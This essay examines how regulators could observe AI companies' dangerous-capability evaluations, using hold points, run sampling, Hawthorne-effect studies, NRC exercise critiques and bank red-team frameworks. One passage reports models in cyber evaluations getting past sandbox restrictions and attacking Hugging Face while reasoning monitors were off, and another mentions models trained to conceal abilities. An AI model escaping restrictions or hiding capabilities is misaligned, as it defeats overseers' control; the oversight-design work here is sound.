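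A company may decide to release a model before it has the test results. An observer might notice that staff talk about the launch date as fixed while the tests are still running, or that the release meeting takes ten minutes. Contracts and launch plans dated before the results would be stronger evidence. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal this problem, because the fault is in how the company used the result. Unlike someone who only reads records, an observer can also ask each decision-maker separately, before the results arrive, what score would make them delay the release. If nobody can name one, the evaluation probably won't influence the decision.

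An observer therefore learns most from watching the choice of risks, the elicitation and the final decision, where much of what matters is said in conversation. Records and repeat tests are better for checking the runs themselves and most of the grading. American rules for storing spent nuclear fuel divide checks in a similar way. Where nobody can inspect a processed material directly, the NRC requires the company to monitor the methods, equipment and people that process it. The company must use both inspection and monitoring if either alone would be inadequate.

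### Hold points and witness points

Engineers have long had to decide when an inspector must be present. For example, an inspector can see whether steel bars are in the right place only before builders pour the concrete over them. Builders therefore mark certain steps in the schedule as hold points or witness points. *Hold and Witness Points*, by the Australian construction company Hutchies, defines a hold point as one that work may not go past until a designated person authorises it. At a witness point, that person may come and inspect, but the work can go ahead without them.

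The person designated to release a hold point doesn't have to be an official. The spent-fuel rules, as printed in FindLaw's *Licensee and certificate holder inspection*, refer to hold points that the company's own representative releases. This kind of hold point can stop a careless worker, but stopping a company whose managers want to continue requires a hold point that only the regulator can release.

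The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide *Construction for Nuclear Installations* (2015) says that a nuclear regulator may impose hold points at steps such as the first concrete or the arrival of fuel on site. It advises regulators to announce these points as early as possible, so that builders can plan around them, and to choose points where they can still see or test the work, especially before an irreversible step. According to the guide, tests before a plant starts up aren't enough because they cannot cover every aspect of the design, so safety depends partly on how carefully people build the plant.

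According to a document published by ARPANSA, Australia's nuclear safety regulator, contractors for the OPAL research reactor had to list the activities in each task in order, including inspections and tests, in their planning documents. Beside each activity they stated the acceptance criteria and any witness or hold point. An AI developer could write its testing plan in the same format, which would set the pass mark and the observer's visits in advance in one dated document.

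The table below suggests where the points might go in the development of an AI model.

| Step | Type of point | What the observer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company settles its list of risks and pass marks | Hold | The dated plan, and which risks the team dropped |
| Team tests saved versions of the model during training | Witness; hold if a warning sign appears | Effort at elicitation, and whether the results reach someone who can stop the training |
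| Team starts a test that could harm outsiders | Hold | Isolation of the test machines, and whether monitoring is running |
| Staff begin using the model inside the company | Hold | Tests of this version, and the permissions it will have |
| Main test runs | Witness | A random selection of runs |
| Grading | Witness | Changes to scores, tasks or pass marks |
| Release decision | Hold | Whether the decision follows from the results and the plan |

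The incidents of 2026 are the reason for the check before a dangerous test. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's test machines had live internet access by mistake, and that OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's reasoning, were not running on the cyber evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An observer with a short checklist could probably have caught Anthropic's mistake, since it takes little time to find out whether a machine can reach the internet. OpenAI's models found their own way past the restrictions, so its machines might have passed an inspection beforehand, but an observer could still have seen that the monitors were not running.

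Internal use needs its own hold point because it can begin long before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that AI agents working inside a developer may have fewer restrictions than the public version, and access to the company's code, model weights and the systems that run its safety evaluations. If the regulator waits for the release decision, the company may already have been exposed to the model for months. The draft SAFE AI Act's power to block a release would come too late to prevent that.

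Checks during training are harder to place. Barnett and Thiergart describe the companies' approach as a search for precursors, which are lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. If the model shows a precursor, the company stops until it has taken precautions. This works only if the dangerous ability does not appear before the next check. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify that assumption, because there is no method for predicting how far apart the two abilities will appear, or whether the model will acquire both at once.

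More frequent checks reduce the danger of missing a precursor, but stopping a large training run for each one would leave many expensive chips idle. A company can avoid this by saving a copy of the model and testing the copy while training continues, but the results are then always out of date. If a round of automated tests takes a week, the model has trained for another week by the time anyone learns that it had crossed the threshold. In the table, these checks are therefore witness points until something worrying appears. A regulator that thought a sudden jump in ability was likely would want hold points throughout, and would have to accept the cost of the idle chips.

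Hold points can cause delays at the other steps too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. If a regulator took two days to release each of five hold points, the waits would use up about 9 percent of that time. Releases might take longer if the regulator's only cyber specialist was ill. A law could set a deadline after which the company may proceed, but that would turn the hold point into a witness point with a delay. It would be better to have few hold points and enough staff to attend them.

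The company may also claim later that the regulator approved the model by letting the work continue. The IAEA's guide says that oversight does not relieve the company of its prime responsibility for safety. An AI regulator should include a similar statement on every release form and make clear that the signature confirms only that the planned check took place.

### How many runs to watch

Suppose the evaluation of the utility attack consists of 40 test runs, of which 3 are flawed, and the observer can attend 10. If she chooses them at random, the chance that all three flawed runs are among the 30 she doesn't see is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38, or about 41 percent, so she has about a 59 percent chance of seeing at least one. If she attends 20 runs, the chance rises to 88 percent. To reach 95 percent, she would have to attend 25.

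| Runs watched, out of 40 | Chance of seeing a flawed run if 1 is flawed | If 3 are flawed | If 10 are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 34% | 78% |
| 10 | 25% | 59% | 96% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% | over 99% |
| 25 | 63% | 95% | over 99% |

Ten good runs are therefore quite strong evidence against widespread carelessness. If a quarter of all the runs were flawed, she would see ten good ones in a row less than 4 percent of the time. But ten good runs are poor evidence against an occasional lapse, and for some dangers one lapse is enough to matter, for instance if the flawed run was the only one in which the model came close to succeeding.

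These figures assume she recognises every flaw she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of catching at least one of the three by watching 10 runs drops from 59 to 33 percent. Sending a better observer to 10 runs may therefore be worth more than sending a mediocre one to 20.

The regulator has no such guarantee if the company chooses the 10 runs, because even an honest manager may invite her to the runs led by his best people. A compromise, such as the nuclear industry's offer to let the NRC choose half of the items in a self-assessment, partly restores the guarantee. If the company picks five sound runs and the regulator draws five at random from the other 35, she has a 38 percent chance of seeing a flawed one.

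The regulator should also draw the runs late. If it announces on Monday that its observer will attend runs 7, 12 and 31, the team has time to take special care with those three. Drawing on the morning of each test day avoids this, but the observer then has to keep the whole period free.

When a few runs will largely decide the outcome, such as those with the strongest elicitation, the observer should attend all of them and choose among the rest at random. She can find a fault that affects every run, such as a wrong setting in the team's software, by watching one run closely, and watching more adds nothing. Sampling mainly helps to catch faults that come and go, such as haste at the end of a week, but these are also the faults most likely to disappear when an observer is present.

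### How people behave when someone is watching

The observer effect, also called the Hawthorne effect, is difficult to measure because a researcher needs to know what people do when no observer is there. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence, since electronic dispensers can count how often staff clean their hands. Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used such a system in two hospital units for eight months, and it also tracked the hospital's hand-hygiene auditors. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.07 times an hour for the same dispensers in the week before. They used dispensers that were out of sight at the same moment 1.48 times an hour.

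In the few minutes before the auditors arrived, the rate was still only 1.50, so staff were reacting to the auditors' presence and had not prepared for it. There was no significant change inside patients' rooms, so the effect seems to have been limited to about the area the auditors could see.

Other hospitals have had similar results. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found that hand cleaning on two transplant wards rose about 2.5-fold in the room nearest the auditor and less further away. The effect was gone within about an hour after the auditor left. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that observers in a Brazilian intensive care unit recorded staff cleaning their hands on 65 percent of the occasions that called for it. Sensors running at the same time recorded 71 percent, so they were not stricter than the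 observers, but they recorded 40 percent when no observer was present. Some of the drop from 71 to 40 percent could be due to the time of day, because the sensors ran day and night.

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, compared the same rooms in a German intensive care unit at the same hours on days with and without an observer. A student watching openly recorded 70 percent compliance with hand antisepsis. The researchers estimate that the usual rate was about 53 percent, but their dispenser counts, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the observer and 2.6 without, would imply about 47 percent. The improvement ended as soon as the observer left, although staff had just had extra training. Rahe and colleagues conclude that the staff knew what to do and did it only when someone was recording it.

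Handwashing takes a few seconds and an AI evaluation takes weeks, so these numbers don't apply to evaluations. An expert review, *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, lists conditions that influence the effect of observation, including how easy the task is and how poorly people usually perform it. A team can easily take more care when a visitor is present, but it can't quickly become more skilled at elicitation. In the German unit, staff cleaned their hands more often under observation but used about the same amount of disinfectant each time. An evaluation team might likewise take more of the steps it usually skips, but do each one about as well as before.

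There is some evidence from more complex work. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. All were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Of those admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the other weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the estimated reduction was 0.12 percentage points. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent.

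The difference is small, and plausible values for the adjusted figure range from 0.22 points down to almost zero (0.01). But it probably wasn't due to chance, because when the researchers assigned inspection dates at random 1,000 times, deaths fell more with the real dates than in 99.5 percent of the random assignments. What staff did differently is unknown, because the study found no significant change in the infections, cardiac-arrest deaths and safety indicators it tracked. In Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die* (2017), Jena called an inspection "an enormous fire drill" for a hospital and said the distraction could well have made patients worse off.

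Together, the hospital studies suggest that observing a test shows a regulator what a company can do but is a poor guide to what it usually does. The result is still useful, because a team that performs badly in front of an observer is unlikely to do better in its ordinary work. If the team performs well, it evidently has the skill, so more training won't fix any carelessness at other times.

The observer effect is not a problem when the observer attends the whole evaluation on which a release depends, because the extra care goes into the test that counts. The patients admitted during inspection weeks really did die less often. The effect misleads the regulator only when the regulator generalises from watched work to unwatched work, as it must whenever it samples runs or grants inspection credit. For a few very important evaluations, attending everything may be better than sampling.

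### Announced and unannounced observation

The most obvious remedy is for regulators to arrive without warning. Charnock and colleagues list four ways to time an assessment inside an AI company: when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced at a time the evaluator chooses.

Surprise inspections keep people from preparing, but people still react to being watched, as the Joint Commission's unannounced inspections show. Preparation hardly matters for handwashing, since nobody needs to rehearse it. Surprise should help more with AI evaluations, because an evaluation team with a week's notice can rehearse.

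Unannounced visits are also inconvenient. The observer may arrive to find that the tests finished yesterday or that the only person who understands them is on holiday. A shared testing calendar solves most of this, as long as the company doesn't know which entries she will attend. Surprise is less useful for stages that consist of meetings, such as choosing the risks, because the team needs the right people in the room and an observer who misses the start will not follow the argument. The NRC probably lost little by arranging its mid-course visits under Procedure 40501 in advance.

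Some hospitals have gone further and used disguised observers, but staff soon recognise them. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-control specialist recalls a nurse going into a patient's room to warn colleagues: "they're out there observing. Wash your hands." Students brought in as observers went unrecognised for about the first month. A stranger with access to unreleased AI models would attract attention much sooner. Deceiving staff would also make them less willing to talk to the next observer.

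### Logs of unwatched runs

A better remedy is to compare what happens with and without an observer, as the hospital researchers did. The company keeps the same records for every run, and the regulator compares the watched runs with a random selection of the others. Suppose the team averaged 12 elicitation attempts per task when the observer was present and 5 when she wasn't. The regulator would then know that her visits had given it too favourable a picture, and roughly by how much. If the two figures were similar, it could put more trust in the unwatched runs.

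Staff who know that someone may read the logs will probably change their behaviour too. But if they believe the regulator might read the log of any run, they have a reason to be careful in every run, which is what the regulator wants. The company must not choose which logs the regulator reads or be able to edit them. The IAEA similarly recommends that companies building nuclear plants keep photographs, and sometimes video, of parts of the plant that will later be inaccessible.

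Reading the logs can be expensive. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after planning for only two. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and running the AI systems that helped them cost about $400,000. They were investigating a major incident, and an ordinary evaluation would presumably produce far less material. Still, the AI systems were often unreliable, so a person has to check much of their output. The logs also leave out the conversations, which are the main reason for sending an observer.

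### Long stays

The other remedy is to stay until people get used to the observer. The expert review of hand hygiene includes habituation as a way to reduce the effect, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments inside AI companies run continuously. Their main reason is that findings soon go out of date, because developers keep changing how they use and monitor their models. Gomez and colleagues agree that checks on a model's behaviour lose their value faster than checks on the company's security systems or management.

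The German study gives some reason to doubt that familiarity is enough to make staff relax. The student, who watched ten sessions, recorded 70 percent compliance. A hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had consistently recorded 80 to 85 percent over the years. Rahe and colleagues think the specialist's authority strengthened the effect of being watched. The comparison is loose, since the two people worked at different times and may have judged doubtful cases differently. But it suggests that staff may never relax in front of someone whose opinion affects them, however long they have known that person. A resident observer's constant presence should still help somewhat.

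A long stay also occupies one of the few qualified observers and gives her more time to adopt the company's outlook. If a regulator with ten such observers stationed two at each of five developers, it would have nobody left for unannounced visits.

The regulator can combine the remedies using less observer time. Suppose it has 25 observer-days for a four-week evaluation with 40 runs. The observer might spend 2 days on the choice of risks and the pass marks, and 8 on elicitation, on unannounced dates. She could attend ten randomly drawn runs in 5 days, follow the grading for 2, and sit in on the release decision for 1. During grading, she would write down her own view of the results before hearing the team's. The other 7 days could go to reading logs of the runs she missed. No study supports this exact split, and the regulator should change it as it learns. If the logs show the same effort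 on watched and unwatched runs, she can attend fewer runs next time and spend longer on elicitation. If they show a large difference, the regulator should give the watched runs less weight and have a second team repeat some of the unwatched ones.

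## Testing the company's judgement against the observer's

A team may work carefully, whether or not a regulator's observer is in the room, and still fail to recognise a bad result. The observer can check for this with a parallel assessment, in which she writes down the problems she sees in a test before seeing the company's conclusions, then compares her list with the team's.

Suppose the observer is watching an evaluation of whether a model could help someone attack a power utility. She notices that the software cut the model off before it had finished six of the tasks, and that the team counted all six as failures. If she points this out, the team will probably thank her and rerun them, but she will never learn whether it would have noticed the problem itself. If she says nothing and the team reports the six results as sound, she knows that they are worthless and that the team can miss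 this kind of fault. The regulator should care more about the team's ability to catch such faults than about the six results, because it affects every test the team runs when she is away.

For the comparison to be fair, the regulator and the company should agree beforehand on what counts as a problem and on when the company's conclusions will be final. During the test, the observer lists the problems she sees, dating each entry and noting the evidence for it, such as the run number. She then deposits the list with her own office, where neither she nor the company can change it. She shows it to the company only after the company has finished its review, including any changes its senior managers want.

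The company and the observer compare their lists, check the facts of any entry that appears on only one, and ask why the other list lacks it. The company may have overlooked a problem, judged it harmless, or deliberately left it out. An oversight suggests the team needs more time or care, a wrong judgement suggests it needs more expertise, and a deliberate omission is a matter for enforcement.

The observer can't always wait. If she sees that a test machine is connected to the internet when it should be isolated, she has to speak up immediately. She can then no longer compare her judgement with the company's on that item, and she should mark it so that nobody later credits the company with finding the problem.

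### How the NRC judges a plant's critique

American nuclear plants already undergo this kind of comparison. Every two years, the NRC watches each plant rehearse its response to a serious accident. Employees decide how severe the simulated emergency is, notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it, estimate the radiation dose, and recommend whether people nearby should shelter or leave. Afterward, the plant writes a formal critique of its own performance. *Exercise Evaluation* (NRC Inspection Procedure 71114.01, 2026) allots inspectors 80 to 85 hours to judge both the exercise and the critique.

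The critique has to identify weaknesses. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) defines a weakness as performance so poor that it would have prevented the plant from carrying out its emergency plan effectively in a real emergency. A slip that a colleague catches and corrects usually doesn't count. But employees can reach the right answer and still show a weakness. For example, they might recommend the correct evacuation based on a dose estimate with the wrong inputs, when the same mistake with other inputs might have sent people the wrong way.

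Before the exercise, the lead inspector discusses the critique with the company, including how the inspectors will know when the critique is finished. During the exercise, the inspectors watch the control room and the emergency centres, keep a chronology and review copies of completed forms. They don't talk to the participants, and they avoid hovering near someone who is about to make an important decision, since that could warn people that something is coming. They also watch the controllers, the staff who run the scenario, because a controller's hint can steer a participant to the right answer and hide a weakness.

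The inspectors then meet on their own to pool what they saw. They can sit in on the company's critique meetings unless the company asks them not to, but they may not reveal the weaknesses they have noted, even those already in the company's draft. This restriction is sensible because if an inspector confirmed the weaknesses the company had found, the company could infer from her silence about the rest of the exercise whether to keep looking. The NRC considers the critique complete when senior managers have seen all the draft conclusions about weaknesses and the company has recorded their questions and comments.

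If a weakness is missing from the critique, the inspectors first check that they have understood the weakness correctly. An inspector in one building may have seen a wrong dose estimate without knowing that someone in another building corrected it. The NRC doesn't require anyone to mention a weakness at a meeting, as long as the company enters it into its system for correcting faults. But the critique has failed if the company dismissed a genuine weakness, even if one of the plant's own evaluators noted it.

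### Penalising the missed weakness

The NRC normally issues no finding for a weakness in a plant's exercise performance if the plant admits it. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains that a weakness that a plant identifies and corrects has little or no direct effect on safety, and that penalising plants for identifying weaknesses might stop them from doing so. The NRC therefore penalises plants for failing to identify or correct weaknesses.

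| What the company's critique did | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Found a weakness and entered it for correction | No finding |
| Missed a failure in one of the most important tasks during a full-scale exercise | White finding |
| Missed a weakness behind a correct answer | Green finding |
| Missed a weakness in a small drill | Green finding |

Unlike a green finding, a white one generally leads to an extra inspection.

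The critiques also affect how closely the NRC oversees a plant. Each plant reports how often its staff classify emergencies, notify the authorities and recommend protective action correctly and on time, and much of this data comes from its own critiques. If the success rate falls below 90 percent, the NRC increases its oversight. An error that the critiques miss goes uncorrected and also raises the reported success rate. Suppose a plant reports 46 successes in 50 attempts, or 92 percent, but two of those successes were errors that its critiques missed. The true rate is 88 percent, so the plant should be getting more oversight.

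The NRC gave the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a white finding for a critique of this kind. During an exercise on 17 April 2012, employees of the plant's owner, NextEra, initially gave the neighbouring states the wrong recommendations for protecting the public. The recommendations became correct as the scenario progressed, but the company's critique over the next two days did not identify the error. The NRC said that some deficiencies are to be expected in a challenging exercise, and that it issued the finding because the critique had failed. NextEra did not contest the finding, and the NRC completed its follow-up inspection in January 2013.

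Seabrook shows that the comparison can expose a real lapse of judgement and that the NRC will act on it. One case can't show how often critiques fail, or how often inspectors and plants miss the same error. The rules also give companies a reason to list everything, because missing a weakness can hurt them far more than finding one. A company that lists 80 trivial faults may cover everything on the inspector's list without having judged which matter. An AI regulator should therefore ask both sides to rank their entries by seriousness, and compare the rankings too.

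In the years between these exercises, the NRC has resident inspectors watch a drill, but tells them not to choose one that the plant is holding for outside observers, such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. Staff may not act as they would in a real event, and if the visitors discuss the drill with them while it is happening, inspectors will learn less from the critique about the plant's own judgement. For the same reason, an evaluation that METR had attended and commented on would be a poor test of whether an AI company can criticise itself.

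### Checking an outside assessment before deciding how much to repeat

A regulator can also compare its judgement with that of an outside assessor brought in by the company. The NRC does this under Inspection Procedure 95003 at plants with multiple or repeated serious problems. These plants need an assessment of their safety culture, which includes whether employees feel free to raise concerns and whether managers take them seriously. An undated draft revision of the procedure, *Supplemental Inspection for Repetitive Degraded Cornerstones, Multiple Degraded Cornerstones, Multiple Yellow Inputs*, requires assessors who do not work for the plant or the utility that operates it.

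The NRC then evaluates the third party's work and makes its own assessment of the safety culture. According to the draft, the scope of the NRC's assessment depends on how it judges the third party's assessment and the company's analysis of what caused its problems. The final version, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022), in force since June 2022, likewise describes the NRC's assessment as "graded", but it requires the NRC to make an independent assessment however good the third party's work is.

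This resembles inspection credit, but the NRC adjusts its effort to the quality of one finished piece of work, which it can examine, rather than to the company's general reputation. The NRC also staffs the team mainly from headquarters and other regional offices, so most members did not oversee the plant during its decline. The team has to consider whether the NRC responded properly to that decline. An AI regulator should do the same, because if a company gets worse under observation, its observers may have made mistakes too.

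An NRC assessor who reads the outside report first no longer makes an independent record. If the report describes low morale in the maintenance department, she will look for it there, and may spend less time on the control room. A regulator could avoid this by doing a small part of its work before reading the report. It might interview 20 employees, then compare their answers with the report's conclusions and decide how much more to do. The draft permits this because it allows the NRC to start while the third party is still working.

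### Estimating what both sides missed

Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many problems are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

Suppose the observer lists 12 problems with an evaluation and the company lists 15, of which 9 are on both lists. The company found 9 of the observer's 12, or 75 percent. If it also found 75 percent of all the problems, its 15 are three-quarters of the total, which must be 20. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of shared entries:

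12 × 15 / 9 = 20

Together the two sides found 18 problems (12 + 15 − 9), which leaves about 2 on neither list. The observer found 9 of the 15 problems on the company's list, or 60 percent, a lower rate than the company's. If she is supposed to be the expert, the regulator should find out why she missed the other 6, although some may concern work she did not attend.

With lists this short, the estimate is imprecise. The two sides have to decide whether, for example, "the model ran out of time" and "the step limit was too low" are the same problem. If they match one more pair, the estimated number of problems on neither list falls from 2 to 1, and if they match one fewer, it rises to 3.5. Someone who knows the subject should do the matching and record the doubtful cases.

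The arithmetic also shows why the observer must keep her list to herself. Suppose she lets slip two of the three problems that the company missed, and it adds them to its report. The company now has 17 entries and shares 11 with her, so it seems to have found 92 percent of her problems instead of 75. The estimated number of problems that both sides missed drops from 2 to about 0.5. The company's judgement looks much more reliable, although nobody understands the evaluation any better apart from those two problems.

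A more serious error arises because some problems are harder to find than others. The formula assumes that a problem the observer found is no easier for the company to find than one she missed. Suppose there are 40 problems, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each side finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each side lists 20 problems, and about 16 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 24, which suggests that the two sides together missed only about one problem, when they missed about 16.

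The two sides in this example have the same blind spots, so their lists overlap heavily even though neither cheated or copied. The formula treats heavy overlap as a sign that both searched thoroughly, so its estimate is too low. Searchers with different strengths cause the opposite error. If the observer looks mainly at elicitation and the company mainly at grading, few entries will match and the estimate will be too high.

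Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several reviewers have separately read the same design or code. When researchers tried it on documents with a known number of defects, the estimates tended to be too low, especially with few reviewers, and here there are only two, the observer and the company. A regulator should therefore treat the figure as a likely minimum. An estimate of ten missed problems is a good reason to repeat the evaluation, but the regulator shouldn't accept an evaluation just because the estimate is two. The figure also gives a misspelled prompt the same weight as an undetected dangerous ability, so the regulator should estimate serious problems separately if there are enough of them.

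### Four ways to compare judgements about an AI model

The designers of a nuclear exercise write the scenario, so they know when the staff should declare an emergency. Most AI evaluations lack this advantage, because nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model can do. An AI regulator therefore has to find other standards for judging the company.

The regulator can have experts regrade a sample of the transcripts (the records of what the model did in each run) without seeing the company's grades. Suppose the company has 400 transcripts and has marked 20 as showing dangerous behaviour. A random sample of 100 would contain only about five of those. Regrading all 20, along with 80 chosen at random from the other 380, would be more informative. If the experts agree about the 20 but find dangerous behaviour in 4 of the 80, then about 19 of the 380 probably show it too, and the company has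 caught about half of the dangerous cases (20 of roughly 39).

The experts and the company agreed on 96 of the 100 transcripts. But when dangerous behaviour is rare, two graders who call nearly everything harmless will agree nearly all the time. The regulator should therefore disregard the overall rate of agreement and ask what share of the dangerous transcripts the company caught.

A second method is to repeat a few tests, preferably those with results close to the threshold and those that the observer and the company interpreted differently. Some difference between runs is normal because a model can answer differently each time. If the model solved 7 tasks out of 20 in the company's run and solves 5 in the repeat, neither team has necessarily made a mistake. But if the plan's threshold for danger is 6, the two results fall on opposite sides of it, and the company should have used more tasks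 or more attempts at each. The regulator should decide before the repeat how large a gap would cast doubt on the original result.

If the second team runs the same software with the same prompts, it can catch an error in how the company ran the test, such as a wrong setting. If it instead receives only the question and does its own elicitation, it can also show that the company gave up too early. This takes far more work, so the regulator might reserve it for the one or two results on which the release depends.

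A third method is to plant faults that the regulator knows about. Software engineers have long added known bugs to a program to see how many their testers find. An AI regulator could mix ten transcripts of dangerous behaviour, already checked by experts, in with the real ones. If the company's graders flag eight, they probably catch less than 80 percent of the real cases, because people tend to plant faults they can easily recognise. A harder test would be to give the evaluation team a model that researchers had trained to conceal an ability, and see whether the team finds that ability.

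Planting faults involves some deception, which can make staff less willing to confide in the observer. The company should tell its employees that these checks happen, but not when. One senior person at the company needs to know which faults are planted, so that nobody delays a release or reports an incident because of a fake transcript. The regulator must remove every planted item before the company calculates its final results.

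The fourth method requires the fewest resources. Before the results arrive, the observer and the team leader each write down what they expect. Suppose he gives a 10 percent chance that the model will solve 6 or more of the 20 tasks, and she gives 40 percent. The model solves 7. This doesn't prove that he understands the model less well, since events with a 10 percent chance do happen, but the regulator can score both of them over 20 or 30 such forecasts. A common method is to subtract the forecast from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it did not, and square the difference. Here he scores 0.81 and she scores 0.36. A lower average score is better.

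Forecasts are useful even before there are enough of them to score. If a team's forecast shows it is nearly certain the model will fail, the team has less reason to keep trying new prompts, so the observer knows to watch its elicitation more closely. A written forecast also makes it awkward to claim after a surprising result that the company had expected it.

### When agreement proves little

All these comparisons can go well and still leave the regulator with a false conclusion. Suppose the company tests its model on simple hacking puzzles with poor tools, and the model fails. The observer sees competent people run the tests correctly, and neither the observer nor the company records any problems. The experts who regrade the transcripts agree that the model failed, the repeat gives the same score, and both forecasts were right. But an attacker with better tools might succeed with the same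 model, and none of the comparisons would reveal this because everyone relied on the same weak test.

Agreement also means little if both sides use the same mistaken standard, such as the Columbia nuclear plant's misreading of its own temperature limit. The observer should therefore work from the original requirement or threat and write down what a good test of it would look like before she reads the company's plan.

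People who have worked in the same few organisations may also share assumptions about what models can't do. The problem is worse if the company and the regulator use the same language model to grade transcripts, because they may make the same errors and their grades won't be independent. The regulator should use human experts to grade at least part of the sample, or use a model from a different developer.

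A company's record of agreement with the observer can also go out of date. When NRC inspectors check whether a plant has corrected an old weakness, they look at its whole history, because the NRC does not treat one success by a well-drilled team as proof. The same caution applies to an AI company, because its team and model may have changed since the last comparison.

If the regulator can make only one further check after the two sides agree, it should give the same question to a second team and have that team design a different test. A third opinion on the original test would take less work, but any flaw in that test would affect it too.

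## Joining the evaluation team instead of watching it

An observer who sees that a company is about to run a weak test can record the weakness, but the company decides whether to fix it. A regulator who joins the team can argue for a better test before anyone runs it. However, once she has helped design the test, she is no longer well placed to judge it.

Financial regulators have long dealt with this problem in supervised attack tests of banks. The bank hires professional testers to attack its live systems as criminals or a hostile state might, and only a few of its staff and the authority's officials know it is a test. The Bank of England has run such tests, called CBEST, since 2014 with Britain's financial regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The ECB published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018.

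The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made these tests compulsory for the banks that matter most to the financial system, normally at least every three years. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), TIBER-EU itself is not legally binding, but the ECB uses it to explain how the banks it supervises should carry out the compulsory tests.

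### One test from start to finish

Suppose the ECB selects a large bank for a test. It notifies a single contact person there and appoints a test manager, an official who makes sure the bank follows the rules. The bank then forms a control team, a small group of insiders who run the test. The bank's defenders must not know about the test. Some members of the control team hold posts to which staff would report a serious attack, so they can stop the defenders from calling the police if they notice the intruders. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the test manager must approve the control team's members.

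The bank next proposes a scope, which lists the functions whose failure would do serious harm, the systems that support them, and the targets the attackers should try to reach. The bank's board approves the scope, and so does the test manager, after consulting the bank's regular supervisors. In CBEST, the regulator starts by naming the services to test, the bank proposes the systems behind them, and the two agree on the targets. The authority's participation probably matters most at this stage, because a bank that set its own scope could leave out an old system it knew to be weak.

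The bank hires and pays two outside firms, one to study the threats and one to carry out the attack. This resembles the arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat so lenient. The test manager can object to a firm that does not meet the legal requirements, and has direct access to both firms when necessary. The Bank of England accredits the firms in advance, and its *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires them to tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank being tested has manipulated the test, for example by warning its defenders or pressing for a favourable report. A firm that hopes for more work from that bank may be reluctant to report it.

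The intelligence firm works out who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, and turns this into scenarios. The test manager approves the firm's report and later the testers' detailed plan. CBEST regulators comment on the threat reports at a three-hour workshop, and the firm must take account of their comments before the reports are final. The bank then approves the final attack plan and only informs the regulator.

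In the EU, the attack must last at least 12 weeks. The test manager attends weekly updates but does not direct the attack. The bank can stop it at any time if it might damage a system. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so that they have time to try the later stages. The test manager must approve each leg-up, and the testers record it in their report. Without that record, a reader might think the testers had broken through the bank's outer defences on their own.

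The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) lets testers and defenders continue part of a test together if a defender discovers it and it would otherwise end early. This is a last resort and requires the test manager's agreement.

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers write a report, and the defenders write their own, comparing what they noticed with what the testers did. The two groups then replay the attack together and hold a joint exercise. Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025) reports that the 2025 revision of TIBER-EU made the joint exercise mandatory. The test manager checks both reports but is only told about the replay and the joint exercise. In CBEST, the testers interview the defenders, and the regulator holds a review workshop with the bank and both firms.

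The bank then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses. At the ECB, a different team, the one that supervises the bank, assesses the results and the plan. In CBEST, the regulator discusses the plan with the bank, agrees changes to it and monitors the fixes, usually for six to 12 months or longer.

Finally, the ECB attests that the bank followed the rules for the test, which allows authorities elsewhere in the EU to accept the test. The attestation doesn't cover how well the bank's defences worked, so a bank can get one even if the attackers reached every target. The ECB can refuse one if the bank tipped off its defenders, whatever the result.

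| Step | Authority's role in an ECB test | Regulator's role in CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the bank | ECB decides | Decides |
| Scope | Test manager approves | Names the services and agrees the targets |
| Hiring the firms | Test manager can object | Accredits firms in advance; consulted on the choice |
| Threat scenarios | Test manager approves | Comments before they are final |
| Attack plan | Test manager approves | Informed |
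| Attack | Test manager gets weekly updates and approves leg-ups | Gets regular updates and agrees leg-ups |
| Going over the attack | Test manager is informed of the replay | Holds the review workshop |
| Remediation plan | Supervisory team assesses | Agrees it and follows the repairs |
| Attestation | ECB issues | No such step |

The ECB's test manager therefore has more control over the attack plan than a CBEST regulator does, but less say in judging the bank afterwards.

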